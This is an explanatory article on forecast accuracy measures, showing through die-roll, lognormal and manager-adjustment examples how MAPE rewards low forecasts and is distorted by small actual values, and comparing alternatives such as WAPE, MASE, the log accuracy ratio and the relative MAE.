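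Some forecasters appear to confuse error with accuracy. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, surveyed 200 demand planners at manufacturing companies and asked for their MAPE at several levels and horizons. For individual items one month ahead, the 103 answers had a median of 31% and a mean of 40%. Weller and Crone thought that some of the highest answers were actually accuracy figures. Some companies also reported larger errors for the near future than for later months, as they would if they had entered their accuracy, which normally falls as the horizon gets longer.

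Some of the high answers may have been correct. A company with many slow-selling products can have a MAPE of 90% or even 150%, but the questionnaire accepted only answers between 0% and 100%.

### What counts as a good percentage

A manager told that the forecast error is 20% will want to know whether that is good. Researchers often answer with a scale that they attribute to a 1982 textbook by Colin Lewis. In its usual form, the scale rates a MAPE below 10% as highly accurate, 10% to 20% as good, 20% to 50% as reasonable, and above 50% as inaccurate. Similar cut-offs are still in use. Bañuelos (2026), in *MAPE (Mean Absolute Percentage Error)*, a guide for the software company Openlayer, rates values under 10% as excellent and 10% to 20% as acceptable.

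It is hard to see what evidence could support one scale for every kind of forecast. Even the naive forecast of the Dow Jones index in the first section, with its MAPE of 1.40%, would count as highly accurate. Kolassa reports in Foresight that he had seen normal MAPEs from 20% to 60% at different grocery companies, for weekly sales one week ahead. The level depended on how many fast sellers a company had, how often it ran promotions, how much fresh produce it sold and how good its data were. On the Lewis scale, none of these companies' forecasts would rate better than "reasonable", and some would rate worse, even if all the companies were doing about as well as they could. For products that sell only a few units, chance alone can produce large percentage errors.

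The result also depends on whether the company measures the error for individual products, for categories or for total sales. In a 2006 survey by the Institute of Business Forecasting that Kolassa discusses, the average MAPE one month ahead was 26% for individual items, 18% for product categories and 13% for total sales. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when products are added together. The forecasts for A, B and C add up to 1,064 units against total sales of 1,102, an error of 3.4%. The same three forecasts are therefore "reasonable" if the company averages the products' percentage errors and "highly accurate" if it measures the error in total sales.

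A fixed target can do harm if nobody can reach it. ISM describes a pyramid of metrics with demand forecast error percentage at the top, but quotes Gartner analyst Cristina Carvallo warning companies not to overemphasize it by chasing infeasible targets. Qu (2026) argues in *Beyond Forecast Accuracy* that the same MAPE can have very different consequences for a business depending on its industry and products.

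A company can avoid some of these problems by comparing itself with its own past. Robert Rieg, also writing in Foresight, did this for a large German carmaker, following sales of three models in six countries from 1991 to 2005. He used the MAD/mean ratio, partly because some months had missing data. For one model in one country, the yearly ratio was 15.1% at the start and 16.0% at the end, with a low of 5.5% in between. Across all the models and countries, he found no general improvement in 15 years. He could not easily tell whether the company had failed to learn or its market had become less predictable, which would have hidden any progress.

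### Comparing with a naive forecast

A benchmark on the same data helps to separate the two. Morlidge arrived at one after a colleague asked him how they would know if they had a good forecast, and he had no answer. He settled on dividing a forecast's MAE by that of the naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales. A ratio above 1 means the company would have done better with the naive forecast.

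He also proposed a rough limit for how low the ratio can go. If sales vary at random around a constant level, the best possible forecast is that level, and its only error is the random variation in the current period. The naive forecast's error also includes the previous period's random variation, so its mean squared error is twice as large. The ratio of the mean squared errors is 0.5, and the ratio of the MAEs is about √0.5, or 0.7. The limit does not hold if sales have a trend or a seasonal pattern that a good method could predict.

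Morlidge tried this on two businesses, a consumer-goods manufacturer with 124 products and 52 weeks of data, and a seller of consumer durables with 880 products and 28 months of data. The ratio was below 0.7 for only 2% of products in the first and 9% in the second. In both businesses, more than a quarter of the products had forecasts worse than the naive forecast, which a MAPE alone would not have shown.

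*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposes that scaled errors should become the standard measure. One of these, the MASE, divides the MAE by the naive forecast's average error on past data. Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), cited by Hewamalage and colleagues, argue that the MASE is difficult to communicate in business because it compares a forecast's errors with errors from an earlier period. A MASE of 0.8 means that the average error was 80% of the naive forecast's average error in the past. This takes longer to explain to a manager than "we were 20% out", and it doesn't show how large the errors were compared with sales.

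The objection is weaker when a report shows two percentages side by side. For the kettle shop in the first section, the forecasts for February to April missed by 55 units in total on sales of 255, a WAPE of 21.6%. Using the previous month's sales as each month's forecast would have missed by 140 units, or 54.9%. Anybody who understands the first percentage can understand the second, and the comparison shows that the shop's forecasts were worth having.

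Claims about how well managers understand any of these figures rest mostly on opinion. In the surveys, forecasters reported which measures they used or what errors they had, but the surveys did not test what managers concluded from them. A direct test would be to show managers the same forecasts summarized by MAPE, WAPE and MASE, and ask them which product needed attention or how much money was at stake, but nobody seems to have published one. The nearest evidence is the apparent confusion between error and accuracy in the survey by Weller and Crone, but their respondents were demand planners, who should know the measures better than the managers they report to. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, adds that practitioners are generally unaware that using the MAPE to choose between forecasting methods favours those whose forecasts are too low.

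## Forecasting a die roll: why MAPE rewards forecasts that are too low

Readers can check Tofallis's point that the MAPE favours low forecasts with a die. In *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, Kolassa and Martin (2011) let each roll of a fair die stand for the demand in one period. If the forecaster has to use the same number for every roll, a forecast of 2 has a much lower MAPE than a forecast of 3.5, even though the average roll is 3.5 and half the rolls are above it.

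| Roll | APE of a forecast of 2 | APE of a forecast of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 250% |
| 2 | 0% | 75% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 60% | 30% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Average | 51.7% | 71.0% |

All six rolls are equally likely, so the average in the last row is the expected APE, which the MAPE approaches over many rolls. The forecast of 3.5 is closer to the actual value for four of the six rolls. Its average APE is still higher, mainly because 250 of the 426 percentage points in its column come from the roll of 1.

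The same sums for other constant forecasts give:

| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected APE | 100% | 59.2% | 51.7% | 60.8% | 71.0% | 81.1% | 109.7% | 145.0% |

A blog post by the software company SAS points out that forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 all have a lower MAPE than a forecast of 3.5, the true average. Forecasting 1, the lowest number on the die, gives a MAPE 12 percentage points lower than forecasting 3.5.

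A shop that used the winning forecast to plan its stock would miss many sales. If it stocked two units for each period and could not keep leftovers, it would sell 1.83 units on average and miss sales of 1.67, or 48% of demand. If it stocked four units, it would miss 14%.

### Why small outcomes count for more

The median is the best forecast for absolute errors in units because only the number of outcomes on each side of the forecast matters. Percentage errors also depend on the actual value y, since each unit of error is divided by y. Raising the forecast by one unit changes the APE by 100 percentage points when the actual is 1, but by only 16.7 points when it is 6. A roll of 1 therefore has six times as much weight as a roll of 6 in choosing the forecast.

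| Roll | Weight (1/y) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 40.8% |
| 2 | 0.500 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 8.2% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 6.8% |

The forecast with the lowest expected APE is the median of these new shares. The median is 2, because less than half of the weight lies on either side of it (40.8% below and 38.8% above). Raising the forecast from 2 to 3 moves it further from rolls of 1 and 2, which have a combined weight of 1.5, and closer to the other four, which have a combined weight of 0.95. The expected APE therefore rises by (1.5 − 0.95) / 6, or 9.2 percentage points, as the table of forecasts shows.

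The same argument works for any positive quantity. Let p(y) be the probability of the outcome y. For a forecast f,

Expected APE = 100 × sum of [p(y) × |y − f| / y]

A small increase in f raises the terms for outcomes below f and lowers the terms for outcomes above it. The rate of change is

100 × [(sum of p(y) / y for outcomes below f) − (sum of p(y) / y for outcomes above f)]

The expected APE is lowest where these two sums balance. The best forecast is therefore the median of the distribution we get by dividing each probability by its outcome and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median, because the weight 1/y is y to the power −1. For a continuous distribution, p(y) is the density and integrals replace the sums.

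Dividing the error by the forecast instead of the actual rewards forecasts that are too high. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and users of machine learning, gives both rules. Dividing by the forecast gives each outcome y a weight of y instead of 1/y. A roll of 6 then has the most weight, and the best forecast for the die is 5.

Sometimes several forecasts tie for the lowest expected APE. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, give the example of a quantity that is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Dividing each probability by its outcome gives weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so exactly half of the total weight is on 1. Any forecast from 1 to 2 therefore has the same expected APE of 40%.

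Because smaller outcomes always get larger weights, the reweighted median can never be higher than the ordinary one. This is true even for a symmetric distribution such as that of a die roll, whose mean and median are equal.

### How far below the mean

Demand for real products is seldom as evenly spread as the rolls of a die. A common model for lopsided sales is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of sales follows a normal distribution. Let m be the mean of the logarithm and s its standard deviation. If z is the logarithm of y, dividing by y is the same as multiplying by exp(−z). The exponent of the normal density then becomes

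−(z − m)² / (2s²) − z = −[z − (m − s²)]² / (2s²) + constant

This is another normal curve with the same width, but its centre has moved down by s². Its median is m − s², so the best forecast for MAPE is exp(m − s²). The mean of a lognormal distribution is exp(m + s²/2), and therefore

Best forecast for MAPE = mean × exp(−1.5 × s²)

The ordinary median is exp(m), which equals the mean times exp(−0.5 × s²).

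| s | Standard deviation of sales, as a share of the mean | Median below mean by | Best forecast for MAPE below mean by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 3.1% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 11.8% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 131% | 39.3% | 77.7% |

For a steady product like the one in the first row, the bias is too small to worry about. It grows with the square of s at first, so it soon matters for products whose sales vary a lot. If average sales are 100 units and s is 0.5, forecasting the true average every time gives an expected APE of 50.5%. Forecasting 69 units every time lowers the expected APE to 38.3%, even though the forecast is 31 units too low on average.

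In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar argues that most forecasters don't make sure that the measure they use to fit a model matches the one they use to judge it, and that both fit the business decision.

When values close to zero are common enough, the best forecast for MAPE is zero. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that if the probability of a value below some small number ε shrinks in proportion to ε, the expected APE is infinite for every forecast except zero. If this probability shrinks in proportion to ε², the expected APE is finite.

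Gneiting's simulated asset price, from the first section, is often extremely close to zero. The statistician, who forecast the true mean each day, had an average APE of about 26 million percent, and the pessimist, who always forecast 0.05, had an average of 1.4 million percent. Forecasting 0.0000000001 every day was useless for predicting the price, but it gave an average APE of 100%, and no forecaster in the study scored better on this measure.

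### Three meanings of "asymmetric"

In an editor's note in Foresight, Gilliland writes that the MAPE penalizes forecasts above the actual more harshly than forecasts below it, and that Armstrong had noticed this forty years earlier. Whether the MAPE does this depends on which forecasts and actuals are compared.

| Actual | Forecast | Error in units | APE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 too low | 50% |
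| 100 | 150 | 50 too high | 50% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 too high | 100% |

The MAPE is symmetric in the sense that, for the same actual value, errors of the same size get the same score whether the forecast is too high or too low. *Error measures* gives the example of an actual of 10, for which forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an APE of 10%.

Swapping the actual and the forecast changes the APE. A forecast of 50 for an actual of 100 has an APE of 50%, but a forecast of 100 for an actual of 50 has an APE of 100%, because the miss is the same and the divisor is half as large. The sMAPE gives both forecasts the same score, but it scores equal misses above and below the same actual differently.

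If the actual is positive and the forecast is not negative, a forecast that is too low also can't be wrong by more than 100%, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. A forecast of zero always has an APE of 100%, so any method with a MAPE above 100% does worse than forecasting zero every time. On the die, a forecast of 5 already does worse than a forecast of zero.

MAPE rewards low forecasts even when errors are too small for this missing upper limit to matter. Suppose sales will be either 80 or 120, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 misses by 20 units in both cases, for an APE of 25% if sales are 80 and 16.7% if they are 120, which average 20.8%. A forecast of 80 has an APE of 0% or 33.3%, which average 16.7%. The lower forecast has the lower average APE because the forecaster has to choose before knowing the actual, and the same miss in units produces a larger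 percentage error when sales turn out to be low.

### Software that minimizes percentage errors

A forecasting program usually fits a model by adjusting its parameters to minimize the loss, a measure of error on past data. If the loss is the MAPE, the fitted model will forecast the reweighted median. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that minimizing the MAPE is the same as minimizing the MAE with each past observation weighted by 1/|y|, so any median regression program that accepts weights can do it.

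They tested the idea on artificial data. They took 1,000 points scattered around a wavy curve, fitted one model to minimize MAE and another to minimize MAPE, and measured the MAPE of both on 1,000 new points. Then they raised the whole curve by different amounts to move the values away from zero.

| Amount added to the curve | MAPE of the model fitted by MAE | MAPE of the model fitted by MAPE |
|---|---|---|
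| 0 | 128.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 72.3% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 51.4% | 39.5% |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 2.39% | 2.40% |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.24% |

Fitting by MAPE helped most when many values were close to zero, and gave no advantage once the values were well above zero. But the first row's MAPE of 94.1% is barely better than the 100% that a forecast of zero would get. Where values could be positive or negative, the fitted curve was at or very near zero.

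De Myttenaere and colleagues recommend fitting models by MAPE for positive quantities that stay far from zero, such as the prices of expensive goods. This is sensible advice about where the MAPE is safe to use, but their results suggest that a company forecasting such prices could fit its model by MAE and get almost the same MAPE. The gains from fitting by MAPE come when values are closer to zero, where it also pulls forecasts furthest below the median.

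Software can also end up with low forecasts when it only compares finished methods by their percentage errors. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* tests this on financial analysts' stock price forecasts, comparing several ways to combine them into one forecast. Combinations that always come out below the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors. When the error was divided by the forecast instead of the actual value, combinations that came out higher did better.

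The same problem can affect public health forecasts. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) notes that influenza forecasters commonly use the MAPE, and calls the quantity it rewards "a nonstandard and rather exotic functional", or an unusual summary of the forecast distribution. A hospital that wanted the expected number of flu cases would get too low a number from a model chosen by MAPE, and the gap would be widest when the size of the outbreak was most uncertain.

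### Taking the logarithm of the ratio

Tofallis proposes replacing the percentage error with the logarithm of the accuracy ratio, which is the forecast divided by the actual:

Log accuracy ratio = ln(f / y)

The natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual is +0.69 when the forecast is twice the actual and −0.69 when it is half, so swapping the forecast and the actual changes only the sign. The logarithm has no upper or lower limit, and a forecast of zero, which always scores 100% on APE, gets an infinitely bad score here. Both the forecast and the actual have to be positive, so the logarithm doesn't help with products that have months of zero sales.

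Tofallis compared the MAPE with the log ratio in simulations where the error multiplied the true value, so that the scatter grew in proportion to that value. For such data, he found that the log ratio was far better at selecting the right model. He also proved that a regression that minimizes the squared log ratio predicts the geometric mean. Models that minimize the MAPE do not predict any simple statistic, which makes them harder to analyse.

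The lognormal product with average sales of 100 and s = 0.5 shows why the two measures choose different models.

| Forecast | Expected APE | Expected squared log ratio | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (mean) | 50.5% | 0.266 | 53.3 |
| 88 (median and geometric mean) | 43.4% | 0.250 | 54.6 |
| 69 (reweighted median) | 38.3% | 0.313 | 61.8 |

The forecast of 69 ranks first by MAPE and last by the log ratio. But the forecast that ranks first by the log ratio, 88, is still 12% below the mean. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean, and for the die it is about 2.99, against an average roll of 3.5. Tofallis's measure, the log ratio, is unbiased in the sense that it penalises a forecast of double the actual value as much as a forecast of half. A company that added up forecasts chosen this way to decide how many lorries it needs would still order too few, unless it corrected for the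 gap between the two means.

The log ratio is also harder to explain to managers than a percentage. Researchers who model the Earth's radiation belts have dealt with this by converting it back to a percentage. A Los Alamos report, *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, recommends the median symmetric accuracy, which is the median size of the log ratio converted in this way. A forecast that is off by a factor of two in either direction counts as a 100% error. Morley, Brito and Welling later presented this approach in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (*Space Weather*, 2018).

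Changing the divisor is a less reliable cure. Kolassa and Martin used the die to examine four alternatives to the APE, one of them the symmetric version, and each could encourage a biased forecast. The best constant forecasts for the other three are easy to work out:

| Error divided by | Best forecast for the die | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual (ordinary APE) | 2 | 51.7% |
| Actual, with a maximum error of 100% | 3 | 44.2% |
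| Larger of actual and forecast | 4 | 33.9% |
| Forecast | 5 | 36.7% |

Capping each percentage error at 100% is equivalent to using the "forecast accuracy" of the previous section. The cap raises the best forecast for the die from 2 to 3. It would not change the best forecast for the product that sells either 80 or 120 units, because none of those errors reaches 100%.

A company can also keep its percentage error and report the bias next to it, as Kolassa (2016) advises in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*. He gives the same advice for the WAPE and the MASE, because both are lowest when the forecast is the median and can therefore reward low forecasts for products with skewed sales. Nicolas Vandeput added the size of the bias to the MAE, both as percentages, in a 2024 forecasting competition that he describes in *Foresight* (2025). If both are percentages of average demand,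 a forecast of 2 for the die scores 52.4% + 42.9% = 95.2%, while a forecast of 3.5 has no bias and scores 42.9%.

### Whether forecasters aim low

This arithmetic does not prove that people judged by MAPE forecast too low. SAS argues that they will do so on purpose if minimizing MAPE is their only objective and they can work out the arithmetic or have read about it. That could cause chronic shortages and poor customer service. Few planners are likely to have MAPE as their only objective, since the sales department will complain if they cause repeated shortages.

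Bower (2025), in *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry*, argues that this incentive matters little in practice and that other factors influence forecasters' behaviour far more. His article is a two-page opinion piece, but the small size of the incentive for steady products gives him some support. With s = 0.1, forecasting the reweighted median instead of the mean would lower a planner's expected APE only from 8.06% to 7.97%, which is too little to justify risking a shortage. With s = 0.5, the reduction is 12 percentage points, which could well decide whether the planner gets a bonus.

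Paul Goodwin's review of twenty years of forecasting practice, also in Foresight, describes pressures that push forecasts up instead. He says political interference is still pervasive and often produces forecasts of what the organization wants to happen. With Robert Fildes and Shari De Baets, he analysed about 147,000 company demand forecasts and found that people often changed the computer's forecast because of irrelevant information. These changes significantly reduced accuracy, especially when they raised the forecast.

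This fits Bower's view better than the idea that planners deliberately aim low, but it isn't conclusive. Upward changes can do the most damage without being the most common, and Goodwin's summary doesn't mention how the companies rewarded their forecasters. Better evidence would come from a company that switched from MAPE to another measure. If the same planners' forecasts rose for erratic products after the switch but did not change for steady ones, MAPE had probably been influencing their forecasts.

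Bower's objection concerns people's motives, so it does not apply to software. A program that minimizes the MAPE will forecast low whatever the sales department wants, and a planner who selects methods by MAPE may unknowingly do the same. A manager who raises such a program's forecasts may be correcting them. For the lognormal product, raising the forecast from 69 to 100 removes the bias and lowers the RMSE from 61.8 to 53.3 units. It also raises the MAPE by 12 percentage points, so the forecast looks worse on a report that shows only the MAPE.

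## Managers' changes to product forecasts: how a few small sales figures dominate the average

Suppose a product sells 100 units a month for eleven months and 1 unit in the twelfth, and the forecast misses by 10 units every month. The APE is 10% in each of the eleven ordinary months and 1,000% in the slow month, so

MAPE = (11 × 10% + 1,000%) / 12 = 92.5%

although every miss is the same size. The slow month accounts for 90% of the total. The WAPE, which divides 120 units of error by 1,101 units of sales, is only 10.9%.

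As with the die roll, dividing by the actual gives small values more weight, so a unit of error in the slow month counts a hundred times as much as one in any other month. Forecasting all eleven ordinary months perfectly would remove 110 units of error and lower the MAPE to 83.3%. Missing the slow month by 9 units instead of 10 would lower it almost as much, to 84.2%.

A much worse forecast can even have the lower MAPE. If another forecaster misses by 50 units in each ordinary month and by 5 in the slow one, the MAPE is 87.5%, but the average miss is 46 units instead of 10.

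### Why more data may not help

As a company collects more forecasts, the average APE normally settles near its expected value, and one strange month matters less. This requires a finite expected value, but the expected APE may be infinite when actual values can come arbitrarily close to zero.

Let p(y) be the probability density of the actual value, and let the forecast f be any positive number. Then

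Expected APE = 100 × ∫ p(y) × |y − f| / y dy

For any actual below f/2, the forecast misses by more than f/2. Suppose the density is at least some positive number c for all actuals between 0 and d, where d is less than f/2. The part of the integral between a tiny value ε and d is then at least

100 × c × (f/2) × ∫ (1/y) dy = 100 × c × (f/2) × ln(d/ε)

As ε shrinks towards zero, the logarithm grows without limit, and so does the expected APE.

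The growth is slow, so it is easy to miss. Suppose the actual value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the forecast is always 50.

| Actual value | Probability | Contribution to expected APE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 90% | 56 points |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 106 points |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.9% | 114 points |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09% | 115 points |

Each further row is a tenth as likely as the one before, but its percentage errors are ten times larger, so it adds another 115 points. A sample of a hundred forecasts will probably contain an actual near 1, and a sample of a thousand will probably contain one near 0.1. The typical MAPE is therefore about 115 percentage points higher with ten times as many forecasts, and it varies just as much from sample to sample.

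De Myttenaere and colleagues proved exactly when this happens. For a positive quantity, the expected APE is finite for every forecast if exact zeros have no probability and the following sum is finite:

Sum over k = 1, 2, 3, … of [k × probability that y is between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k]

When y is between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k, 1/y is between k and k + 1, so the sum closely approximates the average of 1/y. If y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If either condition fails, the expected APE is infinite for every forecast except zero.

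Transport economists face the same problem when they estimate how much travellers would pay to save time, because they divide by a traveller's sensitivity to cost. In *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, Daly, Hess and Train (2012) simulated this division in ten runs of ten million random draws each. When the divisor was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the true average was infinite, but every run produced a finite average. These ten averages had a mean of 60.2 and a standard deviation of 13.9. When the divisor instead followed a triangular distribution, whose density falls to zero at zero, the true average was finite and the ten results had a standard deviation of only 0.01. A researcher who ran the first simulation only once would have seen an ordinary-looking average and had no reason to doubt it.

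Sales in whole units can't come arbitrarily close to zero. If sales are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100 and the forecast is 50, the expected APE is finite, at 191%. But a month with sales of 1 has an APE of 4,900%, so a sample's MAPE depends heavily on whether it includes one or two such months. The standard deviation of a single APE is about 575 percentage points. To estimate the MAPE with a standard error of 5 points, a company would need about 13,000 independent forecasts.

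### Bicycles and household electricity

Small actual values also occur in data unrelated to stock. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, tested machine-learning models on hourly bicycle hire in Seoul and on a household's electricity consumption. The bicycle model had an MAE of 14.57 bicycles and a MAPE of 16.62%. The electricity model had an MAE of 0.0216 and a MAPE of 3.4872%.

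The study reports its MAPE, 3.4872, with a percent sign. Some software returns the MAPE as a ratio, which would make this 349%, but the size of the average error rules that out if the model predicted active power in kilowatts. The household's consumption in these data never falls below 0.076 kilowatts, so an average miss of 0.0216 kilowatts can't produce a MAPE above about 28%.

Liu and colleagues present both results as examples of small denominators inflating the MAPE. A MAPE of 3.5% is weak evidence for that, since many forecasters would consider it very good. The bicycle result is more useful, because a miss of 14.57 bicycles is only 1.5% of demand in an hour with 1,000 hires but 146% in an hour with 10. But Liu and colleagues don't separate quiet hours from busy ones, so it is unclear how much of the 16.6% came from the quiet ones. They also don't explain how they treated any hours without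 hires, for which the APE is undefined.

### Did the managers improve the forecasts?

Companies run into the problem when they check how well their managers forecast. Planning software typically produces a statistical forecast for each product, and managers then change it if they know about something it omits, such as a promotion. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies and concluded that forecasters made too many of these changes.

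Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, showed that the choice of error measure can affect whether managers' changes appear to improve forecasts. Their data covered 412 products from a European manufacturer of household and personal care products between March 2004 and July 2007. Each of the 6,882 records contained the software's forecast for the next month, the managers' final forecast, and actual demand.

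The managers changed 4,779 of the forecasts, or 69%, raising 3,394 and lowering 1,385. Excluding the most extreme changes, the increases averaged about 51% and the reductions 25%.

Demand for the company's products was zero in only 4% of cases, but many APEs were above 100%, even when Davydenko and Fildes left out months with demand below 10 units. Demand for a product changes with the seasons and as the product ages, so even a product that usually sells well has months in which the error is larger than the sales.

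The table compares the software's forecasts with the managers' forecasts where the managers made a change. The trimmed MAPE leaves out extreme APEs before averaging, at a trim level of 2%.

| | All changes | Upward changes | Downward changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE, software | 47.9% | 38.9% | 70.5% |
| MAPE, managers | 56.9% | 61.5% | 45.1% |
| Trimmed MAPE, software | 34.5% | 31.0% | 48.7% |
| Trimmed MAPE, managers | 37.2% | 40.6% | 30.1% |
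| Median APE, software | 25.0% | 25.5% | 23.9% |
| Median APE, managers | 20.0% | 20.7% | 17.3% |

The managers' changes made the forecasts worse when measured by MAPE, but improved them when measured by median APE, whether the managers had raised or lowered them. Judged by MAPE, the company should have told the managers to stop raising forecasts. Trimming reduced the managers' MAPE from 56.9% to 37.2%, so the few cases it removed had accounted for more than a third of the average. After trimming, the software's forecasts still had the lower MAPE.

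The managers' changes brought the forecast closer to actual demand in 57% of cases. Upward changes helped 54% of the time and downward changes 66%. The results were similar for the 147,000 forecasts mentioned in the previous section. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) found in *Forecast value added in demand planning* that changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products.

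### Why the MAPE is hard on upward changes

Suppose the software forecasts 100 units every month and a manager raises the forecast to 150.

| Actual demand | Software's error | Manager's error | Software's APE | Manager's APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 100% | 200% |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 75% | 112.5% |

The manager reduces the error by 50 units in the busy month and increases it by 50 in the slow one, so the MAE doesn't change. But the percentage error falls by 25 points in the busy month and rises by 100 in the slow one. If the software had forecast 150 and the manager had cut it to 100, the MAPE would have improved from 112.5% to 75%, again with no change in the MAE.

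In the company's data, upward changes helped most when demand turned out high and did most harm when it turned out low. Davydenko and Fildes calculated the rank correlation between the improvement from a change and actual demand for each product. It averaged 0.47 for upward changes and −0.44 for downward ones. Dividing by actual demand therefore shrinks the gains from upward changes and magnifies the harm, and does the reverse for downward changes. As in the die roll example, percentage errors favour low forecasts, and here that affects how people's work is judged.

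The managers' increases may still have been too optimistic. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward changes were much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy and more often went in the wrong direction. Its data included an earlier version of this company's records. The finding about direction can't be an effect of the MAPE, because whether a change goes in the wrong direction doesn't depend on the size of the denominator.

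### The average relative MAE

Davydenko and Fildes proposed comparing the two forecasts for each product before averaging over products. For product i, they divided the MAE of the managers' forecasts by the MAE of the software's forecasts for the same months:

rᵢ = managers' MAE / software's MAE

A ratio of 0.8 means that the managers reduced the average error by 20%. If product i has nᵢ forecasts, then

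Average relative MAE = exp[(sum of nᵢ × ln rᵢ) / (sum of nᵢ)]

This is a geometric mean, weighted by the number of forecasts. An ordinary mean would be unfair to the managers. If they halved the error for one product and doubled it for another, the ratios would be 0.5 and 2. The ordinary mean would be 1.25, which suggests that they did harm overall, while the geometric mean would be 1. Comparing the software with the managers instead would invert every ratio, and the geometric mean would invert too, so the conclusion would be the same.

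The formula never divides by a single month's sales, so a month with demand of 1 and an error of 10 adds 10 units to the product's total error, the same as any other month with an error of 10. The method also works when demand is zero, as long as neither forecast is perfect in every month.

For this company the average relative MAE was 0.90, so the managers' changes reduced the MAE by 10% on average. The average relative MAE was 0.96 for upward changes and 0.71 for downward ones. Without the most extreme 5% of products at each end, the three averages were almost the same, at 0.89, 0.96 and 0.73.

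The benefit of the downward changes is well established, since it appeared in every measure that Davydenko and Fildes tried. The 4% gain from the upward changes is less certain. Upward changes raised the MAD/mean ratio (each product's WAPE), averaged across products, from 0.37 to 0.42. With trimming, it rose only from 0.34 to 0.35. Because this ratio doesn't divide by individual months' sales, small monthly denominators can't be the whole reason for the managers' poor score.

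The average relative MAE also leaves out how much each product sells. Suppose the managers cut the MAE of a small product from 2 units to 1 and raise that of a large product from 100 to 150. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.5, and with equal numbers of forecasts their geometric mean is 0.87. The managers appear to have improved the forecasts by 13%, but the total error per month has risen from 102 units to 151. The measure is good for checking whether managers usually improve a product's forecast, but a company that wants to know whether they saved money has to value the errors in money and add them up.

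### Medians, trimming and caps

Other remedies still divide by actual sales but combine the APEs differently. The table shows several of them applied to the product from the beginning of this section, first with a miss of 10 units every month, then with the misses in four of the ordinary months increased to 90 units.

| Summary | Ten units every month | Four misses of 90 units |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 10 units | 36.7 units |
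| MAPE | 92.5% | 119.2% |
| Median APE | 10% | 10% |
| MAPE without the highest and lowest APE | 10% | 42% |
| MAPE with APEs capped at 200% | 25.8% | 52.5% |
| MAPE with APEs capped at 100% | 17.5% | 44.2% |
| Geometric mean of the APEs | 14.7% | 30.5% |

The median APE removes the effect of the slow month, but it also removes the effect of the four bad misses, because fewer than half of the months have changed. So the median result for the European manufacturer doesn't show whether the managers helped. They could have improved the forecasts for easier months while making some of the largest errors larger.

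A trimmed average does reflect the four bad misses here, but somebody has to choose how much to trim. Davydenko and Fildes trimmed 2% to match earlier work. They found that trimming 5% instead would change the results substantially, because nearly all the extreme APEs are high and removing them lowers the average. This distortion also depends on the number of forecasts, so trimmed MAPEs from samples of different sizes are hard to compare.

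Trimming also doesn't separate harmless percentage errors from harmful ones. A forecast of 11 for sales of 1 and a forecast of 1,100 for sales of 100 both have an APE of 1,000%, so a rule based on the APE keeps both or removes both. A company would want to ignore the first error, which is only 10 units, and investigate the second, which is 1,000.

Capping, which statisticians call Winsorizing, keeps every case but replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. It discards less information than trimming, since a very bad forecast still gets a bad score. But the limit is arbitrary, and the slow month can still dominate. In the left-hand column, it contributes about two-thirds of the total under a cap of 200% and almost half under a cap of 100%.

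A smoother version takes the arctangent of the ratio of the error to the actual, which gives an angle of at most 90 degrees. For the product in the table, an error of 10 units in the slow month gives 84.3 degrees and an error of 100 units gives 89.4. Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios, in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, point out that when software fits a model by minimizing this measure, it does little to correct large errors, because reducing them barely changes the score. They fitted a standard smoothing method to 6,000 series of weekly product sales. Fitting by squared error gave an MAE of 231 units in the test weeks, while fitting by the arctangent measure gave about 81,000. Most of the forecasts were similar, but fitting by the arctangent measure left more extreme errors.

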